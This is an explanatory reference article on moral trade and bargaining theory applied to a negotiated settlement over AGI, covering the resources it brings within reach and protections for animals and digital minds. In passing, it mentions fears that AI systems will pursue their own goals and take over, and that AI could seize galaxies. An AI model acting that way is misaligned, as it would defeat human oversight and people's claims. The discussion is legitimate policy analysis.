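# Moral trade between rival value systems in a negotiated AGI settlement

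## What a moral trade is and where its gains come from

A moral trade is an exchange after which each party judges, by its own moral view, that the world is better or that its obligations are better met. Ordinary trade works because people want different things for themselves. Two children who prefer each other's packed lunches, for example, can swap and both eat better. Moral trade works the same way, except that the parties differ in their moral convictions rather than their tastes. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea under that name and wrote mostly about friends, donors and voters. Researchers who study advanced AI have since applied it to a much larger case, in which states or groups with rival values negotiate over control of AI and the resources it brings within reach, instead of fighting for all of it.

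In Ord's leading example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants fewer animals to suffer in meat production. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He thinks that animals do not matter morally, and he eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Paul would not have changed his diet for the animals' sake, but by accepting a small inconvenience he now directs several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about. Victoria, who used to give poverty charities about $100 a year, roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

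Ord's formal definition is narrower than the one above, because it covers only trades made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. It excludes, for example, two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign. Both think the swap makes the world better, but it depends on their different needs, and they would have made it even if they agreed on every moral question. The wider definition is more useful for a bargain between states, since several of the possible gains would exist even if the parties had the same values. Under either definition, only the parties are sure to see the trade as an improvement. Ord concedes that a moral trade can make things worse in the view of people outside it, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade.

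### Two kinds of trust

Ord sees a lack of trust as the main practical obstacle, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other party will do what it promised. Paul eats most of his meals out of Victoria's sight and the deal has no end date, so she cannot fully verify that he is keeping his side of it. The friends can check on each other occasionally and end the deal if one of them cheats, which gives both a reason to stay honest for as long as they value the deal's future. They can also put money in escrow and lose it if they break their word. If the sum is large enough, this works even when cheating is rarely caught.

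Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was about to turn vegetarian regardless, Victoria gets nothing for her side of the trade. Neither receipts nor contract law can establish what he would have done, and Paul himself may not know what he would have been eating three years from now. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character. He also describes a perverse incentive for someone who sees nothing wrong in eating meat to take it up in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Both kinds of trust seem hard to establish between rival governments negotiating over the long-run future, because the time horizon is very long and neither side has much reason to believe what the other says about its intentions.

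The best-known kind of moral trade in practice is vote swapping. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, and each promised to vote for the other's candidate. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, while Nader's national total stayed the same, which mattered because 5 percent would have qualified him for federal funding at the next election. California threatened the sites with prosecution, but a federal appeals court later held that the swaps were constitutionally protected speech, as JURIST reported in *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007). A British site, Swap My Vote, arranged similar pairings for the 2024 general election. Factual trust, meaning trust that a partner will vote as promised, rests there on little more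 than good faith. In the site's *FAQ*, the organisers tell users "you are responsible for trusting your partner" and ask them not to photograph their ballots. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) reported that the Green party had only four target seats, which also limited trading because there were few places where a vote swapped to the Greens could help elect anyone.

### Sole control or a settlement

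Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at that work. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems would speed up the research that improves them, a process they call an intelligence explosion. A state that went through it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. In this literature, those resources include other star systems as well as Earth's economy.

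Two governments that face this prospect can each try to win, or they can negotiate. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. At the start of June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

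An AGI settlement is an agreement between states or groups about who controls advanced AI and the resources it makes available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something different, a halt to the development of superintelligence until it can go ahead safely, chiefly for fear that AI systems will pursue their own goals and take over. A halt could buy time for a settlement, but it would not by itself divide control or resources. The research organisation Forethought has done much of the work on how to divide them. Its *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) includes the argument that a deal must be made early, before the parties know who will win, because a power that has pulled ahead has little reason to share.

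Ord doubted that moral trade could match the gains from ordinary trade, partly because counterfactual trust is hard to get. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is more optimistic about a world with superintelligence, where AI delegates could search for mutually beneficial deals with almost no effort and contracts might become impossible to break. Such contracts would do much to solve the problem of factual trust. They would help less with counterfactual trust, because they bind a party to its promise but don't show what it would have done without the deal.

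### The no-deal outcome and the Nash bargain

Every negotiation has a no-deal outcome, which is what each party expects if the talks fail. For Victoria and Paul, it is the life they led before. For two powers in a race, it is the race itself, including each side's chance of winning and whatever damage they do along the way. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent and that any one party can bring about the no-deal outcome by refusing. A deal therefore has to leave each party at least as well off as no deal would.

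A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement. When no such change remains, the outcome is Pareto optimal. Ord plots the options on a graph, with one party's moral assessment on each axis, so the possible deals are the points above and to the right of the default. Sometimes there are no such points, and the parties have to create new options. He imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, though each rates joining the other's project slightly below working alone on their own. They can toss a coin to decide whose project to join, or they can choose one project and have its owner redirect some donations to a charity the other person prefers.

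Usually there are many Pareto improvements, and the parties disagree about which to take. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed that they choose the outcome where the product of their gains over no deal is largest. In his example, Bill owns five goods, Jack owns four, and each assigns his own value to every item. Under the Nash solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Much of the gain comes from the pen, which is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, a larger total but a smaller product of 56 (this reference's arithmetic, from Nash's table). Maximizing the product disfavors lopsided deals. It also gives the same answer whatever units each party uses for its own value, whereas the answer from maximizing the sum can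 change with the units.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The parties leave no mutual improvement unused, and parties in identical positions get identical results. The units used to measure each party's preferences don't affect the bargain. Removing options the parties would not have chosen doesn't affect it either, though Kıbrıs notes that theorists still dispute this last condition. He adds that the rule can be read as a forecast of what bargainers will do or as advice to an arbitrator. It is only a loose forecast of what states will do, because Nash assumed equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences.

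The terms of a deal depend heavily on what each side could expect without one. Suppose two powers are dividing 100 units of resources, and each considers twice as many units twice as good. In a contest, one could expect 40 units and the other 10, with the remaining 50 wasted. Those 50 units are the surplus from a deal, which is what remains after each power gets as much as it could expect from a contest. The Nash bargain splits the surplus equally, giving the powers 65 and 35. If the weaker power could expect 30 from a contest instead of 10, the split would be 55 and 45 (this reference's arithmetic). Each side therefore has a reason to strengthen its own fallback before the talks begin and to worsen the other's, including through threats.

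### Three shapes of value

The size of the gains also depends on how a party's value grows with the resources it controls. With linear value, twice the resources are twice as good, however much the party already has. With diminishing (concave) value, each extra unit still adds something, but less than the one before. Bounded value has a ceiling, and a view is easily satisfied if it comes close to that ceiling with few resources.

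The table gives one example of each curve for a party that might control up to 1,000 units. Each figure is the share of the value the party would get from all 1,000 units.

| Resources held | Linear | Diminishing | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 33% | 51% |
| 100 | 10% | 67% | 92% |
| 500 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(This reference's arithmetic. For resources *r*, linear value is *r*, diminishing value is the logarithm of *r* counted from one unit, and bounded value is *r*/(*r* + 10).)

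The linear party values half of the resources half as much as all of them, and the other two parties value half nearly as much as all. Given a choice between 500 units for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing, the linear party is indifferent, while the other two take the 500.

It is not always obvious which curve describes a moral view. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is linear because twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. Wanting a particular language to survive is much closer to bounded. But Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that a view that puts a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole behaves in practice as if it were linear. The universe is very large and may hold many other civilisations, so humanity can move the total only slightly, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line. A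 party is easily satisfied only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference that humanity makes.

A person's curve can also look different at different levels of wealth. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers people who have strongly diminishing wants for some goods and a linear want for others. A bargain today might give them most of what they want by supplying the goods they soon have enough of. After AGI has made them very rich, only the linear want is left, and it is much harder to satisfy. So the gains from a negotiation can depend on when it happens, even if nobody's values change.

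### One party's curve and two parties' frontier

A value curve describes one party, while the frontier is the set of outcomes available to two parties together in which neither can do better without the other doing worse. The curve and the frontier are easy to confuse because both can bend.

In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff between 0 and 1, which is mathematically the same as dividing one pie, and each gets nothing if the talks fail. If both have linear value, the frontier is a straight line, and the Nash bargain gives each side half of the pie and half of its maximum value. If each side's value is instead the square root of its share, the frontier bows outwards, and the same even split gives each side about 71 percent of its maximum. If only the candidate country has the square-root curve, it is the more easily satisfied party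 and still makes a larger deal possible, but the Nash bargain leaves it with a third of the pie. In general, Kıbrıs reports, a bargainer does better under the Nash rule when the opponent is more averse to risk.

A frontier can also bow outwards when both parties value resources linearly. Suppose two such parties are dividing two regions, which one party values at 9 and 1 and the other at 1 and 9. If they split both regions in half, each party gets 5, but if each takes the region it prefers, each gets 9 (this reference's arithmetic). So linear value does not rule out large gains. The bad case is when both parties have linear value and want the same resources for rival uses.

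### Five sources of gain

The gains from a settlement can come from five sources.

- **Avoiding the cost of a contest:** the parties keep what they would have spent or destroyed in opposing each other.
- **Valuing different things:** each party gives up what matters less to it for what matters more, as when one wants habitable planets and another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space.
- **Pooling risk:** parties that each stand to win or lose nearly everything exchange the gamble for guaranteed shares.
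- **Hybrid goods:** one use of resources rates highly on two value systems at once, such as a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, built by one party that cares about bliss and another that cares about wisdom.
- **Shared goods:** the parties pay together for something that they all want to exist, at a level that none of them would pay for alone.

Only two of the five, valuing different things and hybrid goods, need the parties' values to differ. Contests show why the others do not, although Ord's own illustration involves a sharp disagreement. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal survives a fair amount of overconfidence. If each thinks their own side's campaigners twice as effective as the other's, the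 two gifts together are worth the same to each of them as $500 for their own cause, and the trade still pays as long as money does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam. But the saving comes from cancelled effort, and two powers with identical tastes, each wanting sole control for itself, would save just as much by not fighting. (Ord would count even these as different values, since the same principle, "my own side first", gives each of them a different aim.)

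The gains from risk pooling depend on how each party's value changes with resources. Two parties with the same diminishing returns to resources both gain, while two parties whose value rises linearly gain nothing, however much they disagree. Gains from shared goods require some agreement in values. Forethought's essay on early agreements describes how a person may find it too costly to give more money to a moral cause alone, yet gladly do so if many like-minded people each give a little at the same time. But anyone in the group can hold out for better terms.

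Only some kinds of difference between values help trade. Forethought doubts that hybrid goods will do much for two linear views, because the best use of resources on each view is likely to be so specific that no compromise design comes close to both. Similar values can even make trade harder. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, and both believe that nobody can worship two at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but each would probably gain more by trading with her.

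## Protecting animals and digital minds: compromise compared with a contest

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an early worked example of an AGI settlement, in which two movements race to build the first AGI and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to leave wilderness as it is, including all the suffering in it, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each side rates total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0. If they are equally likely to win, the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

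Tomasik then looked for a deal worth more than 50 to each side. The welfarists might offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the large animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals or wildlife simulations without the suffering. He supposed the ecologists might find this about 60 percent as good as winning, so each side would get 60 for certain. The robots are probably the weakest part of the offer. Tomasik conceded they might suffer somewhat too, and he cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to know there are predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".

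### Why the frontier bulges

Tomasik invented the figures of 60, but the reason such a deal can work is general. The two sides rank animals differently. The welfarists care about how many animals suffer, and insects far outnumber bears. The ecologists in this story care more about the variety of species, and about big, majestic animals, than about the number of termites. So the welfarists can begin with changes that matter a lot to them and little to the ecologists. Once those run out, each further gain for the welfarists requires a larger sacrifice from the ecologists.

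Tomasik drew the result as a curve and illustrated it with a formula in which the ecologists get 100 − *x*²/100 if the welfarists get *x*. The ecologists lose 4 points when the welfarists gain their first 20, and 36 when the welfarists gain their last 20 (this reference's arithmetic). A contest's expected outcomes lie on the straight line between the two total victories, because any increase in one side's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount. The curve is above that line except at its ends, and the gap between them is what the parties can gain by compromising. When the welfarists get 60, the formula gives the ecologists 64, so the ecologists could get 4 points more than in the 60/60 deal without the welfarists losing any.

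If the ecologists valued every wild animal equally and the welfarists wanted each one gone equally strongly, neither side could give up something that mattered more to the other. Each point one side gained would be a point the other lost, so the curve would flatten into the straight line. The best even deal would then be 50/50, the same as the expected value of the race. The sides would still avoid the losses from racing, which Tomasik's figures leave out, but the compromise itself would add nothing. Diminishing returns wouldn't change this, because if one side's loss always equals the other's gain, a value curve that bends down for one side bends up for the other.

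Two parties can also have nothing to gain from compromise even when neither objects to the other's goals. Tomasik imagined one faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Each values resources linearly, and the paperclip faction has twice the power. Neither has any reason to prefer a guaranteed two-thirds and one-third split to a gamble for everything with the same odds. But if somebody designs a staple that can hold paperclips, the staple faction can offer to fill its staples with paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources.

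### Unequal odds

The 60/60 bargain also requires fairly even odds. Suppose the ecologists have a 90 percent chance of winning. They can expect 90 points from the race, and the welfarists can expect 10. The bargain would gain the welfarists 50 points but lose the ecologists 30, so the ecologists would refuse it. In general, neither side will accept fewer points than 100 times its probability of winning.

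Deals are still possible at these odds, but on different terms. The table applies the Nash bargain to Tomasik's formula, with the ecologists' figure first in each cell.

| Odds of winning | Least each side will accept | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50 / 50 | 63 / 61 |
| 80% / 20% | 80 / 20 | 88 / 34 |
| 90% / 10% | 90 / 10 | 95 / 22 |
| 10% / 90% | 10 / 90 | 15 / 92 |

(The 80/20 bargain is Tomasik's, to the nearest step in his table. The other rows are this reference's arithmetic.)

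At 90/10 the welfarists more than double what they could expect from the race, and the ecologists gain too. The ecologists do much worse when they are the weak side, rising only from 10 to 15, because the formula is lopsided. Raising the welfarists from 0 to 20 takes 4 points from the ecologists, while raising the ecologists from 0 to 20 takes about 11 from the welfarists. A weak party's prospects therefore depend on its odds and on how little the strong party must give up to grant the weak party's most urgent wishes.

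Tomasik accepted that compromise is a matter of "might makes right". He saw no way around weighting it by power, even though people may think it fair to give everyone an equal say. He also warned small movements against settling too early. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is tiny but might grow, so he wouldn't give up its future claims for a small concession now. He compared the choice to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that.

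Animals have no power of their own, so they get only what the people who care about them can win in a contest or negotiate in a compromise. Forethought points out that past movements against discrimination and cruelty made progress partly because the victims could protest, strike and argue for themselves, which animals can't do. AI systems can talk, but their makers could design them never to complain.

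### Buying protection for digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI system or a simulated person. Nobody has established that such minds can feel anything. If they can, the future might contain enormous numbers of them, and some might suffer because the most efficient way to build or train them hurts them.

In one of Tomasik's scenarios, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners demand a ban. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company keep using the algorithm only where it can convince an ethics committee of a clear need, much as in present-day disputes over animal testing. The campaigners prevent most of the suffering and the company keeps the uses it values most, so this bargain has the same structure as the bargain over insects and bears.

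He also described a direct trade. People whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering could offer others stars and planets, or their chance of controlling them, in return for running slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. The neighbours of a polluting factory might similarly pay it to install a filter. People with this aim can give up most of what they have, since they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything themselves. Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonisation, but he would let others pursue it and hope for safeguards against suffering in return.

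Forethought claims that even if most people care little about digital welfare, a minority who do care could bargain for large improvements, provided that these cost everyone else little. The cost the minority can cover depends on its wealth. If the minority holds a share *s* of all resources, and protection costs everyone else a fraction *c* of what they own, the total cost is *c*(1 − *s*). The minority can pay at most *s*, so it can fully compensate the others only if *c* is no more than *s*/(1 − *s*). By this reference's arithmetic, a minority with 1 percent of all resources can cover a cost of about 1 percent of what the others own, and a minority with 10 percent can cover about 11 percent.

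The limit is the same whether the majority values additional resources linearly or with diminishing returns, because full compensation leaves them as well off as before. But it applies only if the minority's resources are as useful to the majority as those the majority gives up. Distant galaxies, for example, might not make up for lost computing power on Earth.

How much protection a minority could buy therefore depends a good deal on the engineering. If painless methods cost the majority half a percent of their resources, a 1 percent minority could protect every digital mind and keep about half of its own share. If they cost 10 percent, supporters would need about 9 percent of all resources to pay for full protection. A smaller group could still buy partial protection, starting with the measures that prevent the most suffering per unit of resources. At a cost of 5 percent, a 1 percent minority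 could cover about a fifth of the total cost (this reference's arithmetic).

The argument so far treats the minority as one buyer, although each member would prefer the others to pay. The minority also needs counterfactual trust, meaning confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without payment. If the painless algorithm was going to become the cheapest one anyway, the minority has bought nothing. A market in protection also gives people a reason to mistreat digital minds, or threaten to, so that somebody will pay them to stop.

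A minority also needs resources of its own before it can trade. Forethought warns that if power ends up with very few people, they are less likely to include anyone with the right moral view. For digital minds, *s* could then be zero, and nobody would trade for their protection even if it took very few resources.

### How many people care

Recent surveys suggest that the minority isn't negligible, but its size varies a lot with the question. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as perceiving things and having feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from a point of view of one's own. They asked both groups whether people should protect the welfare of AI systems that have such experience,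 for the systems' own sake. Both groups were split, with no significant difference between them. Support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses.

A poll in June 2026 gave a much more lopsided result. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for The Center Square, a news service, and 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, according to The Lion's *Poll* (2026). Only 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12 percent weren't sure. Among people aged 18 to 29, 21 percent supported eventual eligibility.

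These results don't contradict each other. Respondents in Dreksler and colleagues' survey had to suppose that the AI could feel, while the 2026 question, as The Lion reports it, didn't mention feeling. The 2026 question was also about legal personhood, which goes well beyond protection from suffering. Many people would punish cruelty to a dog without thinking that a dog should be a legal person. The 2024 question is therefore more relevant to a trade that secures protection.

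The choice of sample also matters. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey that gave the same questionnaire to a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The Prolific group expressed less moral concern for AI, although its members had more experience with AI and were more liberal. Demographic differences explained only about 4 percent of that gap. Much research on digital minds relies on Prolific, so it may misestimate the public's moral concern for AI.

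Pauketat and colleagues also found that 66 percent of the representative group supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. Such a ban might give the minority who only want to prevent digital suffering everything they want without having to offer anything in return, because there would be no digital minds to suffer. But people who want vast numbers of happy digital minds to exist would lose nearly all of what they hope for. Forethought lists majority bans on things that minorities prize among the main obstacles to moral trade.

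None of these questions measured what people would give up, and *s* in the calculation is a share of resources, not of voters. Forethought estimates that billionaires' annual giving to all causes combined is about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn. Suppose, for illustration, that the 11 percent in the 2026 poll held 11 percent of all resources. If they spent everything on protecting digital minds, they could cover a cost to everyone else of about 12 percent. If they spent 6 percent of their holdings, they could cover about 0.7 percent (this reference's arithmetic). The second figure seems the better guide to what people with ordinary sympathy would pay for, though a few people who care about little besides digital minds could raise it considerably.

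Some of the disagreement is also about facts. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public gave a 5 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed, a 30 percent chance that they would exist by 2034, and a 60 percent chance by 2100. The median member of the public would need to be 67 percent confident before giving an AI system at least some moral consideration. Strong evidence that AI systems can feel might therefore enlarge the minority without anyone changing their values, while evidence that they can't would remove most of the reason to make concessions for their protection.

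### Why a good bargain might still fail

Tomasik asked why, if compromise is so attractive, two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each and avoid injury. They may disagree about who would win, as human rivals can. Under Tomasik's formula, a deal is still possible if both sides are slightly overconfident, with each putting its own chances at up to about 62 percent. If both sides think they have a 70 percent chance, each demands at least 70, but giving the welfarists 70 leaves the ecologists with only 51 (this reference's arithmetic).

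He replies that rational people should treat each other's beliefs as evidence and move towards a common estimate, and he hopes that very rational future agents will have little trouble doing so. This is less reassuring in an arms race, where, as he noted, each side may have a reason to deceive the other about its strength.

A second difficulty is that some parties might have increasing returns to resources. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half the maximum, so the agent would rather fight. Tomasik thought such agents were rare. That may be true of people today, but it is a guess about the values of whoever holds power after AGI.

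Sacred values can also block a deal, because offering people money for something they hold sacred may make them less willing to compromise. Tomasik replied that people seem more willing to compromise when the other side also gives up something sacred. If so, a government that regards protecting digital minds as a duty might respond better to a matching moral concession than to a payment in planets.

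The problem of verification is harder to answer. Tomasik worried mostly about distance, because the rulers of a remote galaxy who broke their promises might destroy the inspectors. He suggested mixing the factions within each galaxy so that they could check on each other locally, and settling the terms before anyone sends out the first probes. Digital minds are hard to verify even at close range, since an inspector might confirm that a company runs the agreed algorithm and still not know whether running it causes suffering. In both groups that Dreksler and colleagues surveyed, the median respondent gave only a 60 percent chance that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

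The last problem is enforcement. Tomasik described the race for AGI as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. But he noted that the race has many intermediate steps, and when a game is repeated, cooperating can be the better strategy. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, strategies did well if they began by cooperating and then answered cheating with cheating. Tomasik therefore advised people who want to reduce suffering to offer cooperation first and withdraw it for a while if others don't return it.

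That advice works only while the factions will have to deal with each other again. Once one faction controls everything, it can keep the resources it received and drop the protection it promised in return. Tomasik called for urgent research into how a compromise could hold under those conditions. The minority could hand over its resources in instalments and hold some back, but only while the majority can't take them.

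## One galaxy for some and the rest for others: dividing regions and preserving cultures

Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists had to agree about the same animals on the same land. If space settlement opens up far more room, rival groups could live apart and each run its own region as it likes. In an example from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, most people hold fairly common-sense ideals, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible. The majority keeps the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future very close to the best it could have had.

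In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes the majority's ideal as a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many cultures. Earth is a natural paradise, and very few animals or digital minds suffer. All of this would fit inside our solar system, so one galaxy would be more than enough. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about how much of the universe humanity would keep if AI systems came to dominate it, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. The utilitarians would therefore give up very little by leaving one to the majority, since a party whose value is proportional to the number of galaxies it controls would lose only about one four-billionth of its maximum.

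A group that wants to preserve its way of life could settle for much less than a galaxy, such as the solar system, Earth, or part of Earth. MacAskill notes that on some conservative and religious views, new technology could keep eroding traditional life even in a rich and free world. People with such views need hardly any extra matter or energy, only a place that their neighbours' technology doesn't transform. The neighbours can provide one by staying away, giving up little in the process.

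The parties would strike this bargain before anyone had reached the other galaxies, so they would be exchanging claims rather than territory. *on owning galaxies* is skeptical of such claims, and attributes the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination about the future. One reply sketches how property could survive. In its scenario, policy-makers ask well-behaved superintelligences how to get through the transition safely, and the new order grows out of the old one, partly because the people in charge are rich and want to keep it going. Both positions are speculative. A claim to a galaxy is worth something only if the AI systems that could seize the galaxy respect the claim.

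### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) put percentages on a similar division between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing than people can from each unit of resources. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than a brain, use much less energy, copy themselves at will and feel pleasures that no human can. The paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, is the draft of a chapter published in 2021.

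The paper compares three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90 percent as desirable as giving humans everything.

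The utilitarian figure follows directly from valuing resources linearly. The human figure is a judgement, and it depends on digital minds making the world astronomically richer. If total resources grow more than 10,000-fold, humanity's 0.01 percent is more than everything people own today. If the parties are dividing 4 billion galaxies, humanity's share is 400,000 of them (this reference's arithmetic). But if they are dividing only Earth's present economy, 0.01 percent would not be a good outcome for humans.

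Shulman and Bostrom think such a division is harder to maintain than to describe. Digital minds could soon vastly outnumber people. If every mind had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live, and if every mind had a vote, humans would lose control of the property laws that protect their share. The division therefore has to fix a share for each group rather than each individual. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, or a rule that anyone who copies themselves must share their vote with the copies. They think a lasting human privilege could be defensible, and compare it to the protection societies already give the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

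### Three pairings against an even lottery

How much parties gain from dividing the galaxies depends on what kinds of parties they are. The table compares division with an even lottery, which gives each party a 50 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise nothing. A value of 1 is what a party would get from controlling all 4 billion galaxies. The easily satisfied party gets 99 percent of that value from a single galaxy.

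| Pairing | Even lottery | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Easily satisfied and linear | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.99 and almost exactly 1 |
| Both easily satisfied | 0.5 and 0.5 | almost exactly 1 each |
| Both linear | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

(This reference's arithmetic. In the mixed pair the easily satisfied party gets one galaxy. In the other pairs each party gets half of them.)

An easily satisfied party and a linear one, which values each additional resource equally, gain about as much from dividing regions as two easily satisfied parties do, so only one party needs to have modest wants. Two linear parties gain nothing from the division except avoiding the losses of a contest.

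The mixed pair can also make a deal when the odds are very uneven. A linear party that is 99 percent sure of winning expects 0.99 from the lottery but gets almost 1 by giving up one galaxy, while the other party's expected value rises from 0.01 to 0.99 (this reference's arithmetic). The linear party gains as long as its chance of losing is greater than one in 4 billion, and few parties could honestly be surer of victory than that.

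One galaxy is only the minimum the easily satisfied party needs. Under the Nash bargain, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over no deal, it would get about 6,300 galaxies if the odds were even and its value from *r* galaxies were *r*/(*r* + 0.01). Almost all of those galaxies would benefit it very little, but giving them up would lose the linear party less than two millionths of its maximum value, so the transfer still increases the product (this reference's arithmetic).

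The result for two easily satisfied parties has one important exception, which is that two cultures with modest needs may need the same place. If both want all of Earth to live by their own customs, the other 4 billion galaxies don't help, and the lottery and the division may be equally bad for them.

### Location, type, time and risk

Treating all galaxies as alike may understate how well two linear parties can do. Forethought lists several differences that would still allow trade in a very advanced society, even if neither party is easily satisfied.

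Some groups may value the solar system for its own sake, while others care only about how much matter and energy they control. Suppose one party places 90 percent of its value on the solar system and its neighbourhood, and another cares only about quantity. If the first takes the neighbourhood and the second takes the rest, the first gets 90 percent of its maximum and the second gets almost 100 percent (this reference's arithmetic). Parties can also divide resources by type. A group that wants to live on rocky planets with mild climates has little use for star systems without them, but a group that wants only computing power can use those systems.

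Parties can also trade across time. Some people would want benefits soon, perhaps so that those alive today can enjoy them, while others don't mind waiting. If an impatient group discounts the future by 2 percent a year, it values a unit of resources in a hundred years at only about a seventh of a unit now. It would gladly give up seven future units for one today, and a patient group would accept (this reference's arithmetic). Repeated over long periods, such trades would leave patient people with most of the resources in the distant future. Forethought raises this possibility when discussing which values are likely to prevail in the long run. The people who later have to give up the resources may not share the impatience of those who agreed to the trade.

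Finally, parties may differ in their tolerance for risks that nobody can remove. Even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. If the chance is 50 percent, a party with linear value counts that galaxy as half a galaxy. A cautious party might count it as a quarter, so both would gain if the cautious party traded three such galaxies for one safe galaxy nearby. Trades based on different forecasts may become rarer, however. Forethought expects that people with superintelligent advisers would disagree less about what will happen.

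Two parties that value resources linearly have nothing left to trade if they both want as much computing power as possible, want it equally soon, and have the same attitude to risk.

### Hybrid goods

Such parties can still gain from a hybrid good, such as Forethought's society of blissful and wise beings. In this example, hedonists think only pleasant experience matters, while the other party cares mainly about wisdom, whether or not it feels pleasant. They could split their resources and build two societies, or build the shared one. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

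If two parties each control half of the resources and value them linearly, sharing a society can at most double what each would get alone. Going it alone gives each party 0.5. Suppose that each unit of resources put into the shared society is worth a fraction *h* of the best possible unit on either view. If they put everything into that society, each party gets *h*, which cannot exceed 1. Each gains 80 percent if *h* is 0.9, but they are better off living apart if *h* is below 0.5 (this reference's arithmetic).

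Unequal shares make agreement harder. If one party holds 10 percent of the resources and the other 90 percent, the smaller party could gain up to tenfold, but the larger one could gain at most 11 percent. The larger party would gain nothing unless it valued the shared society at more than 90 percent of its own ideal.

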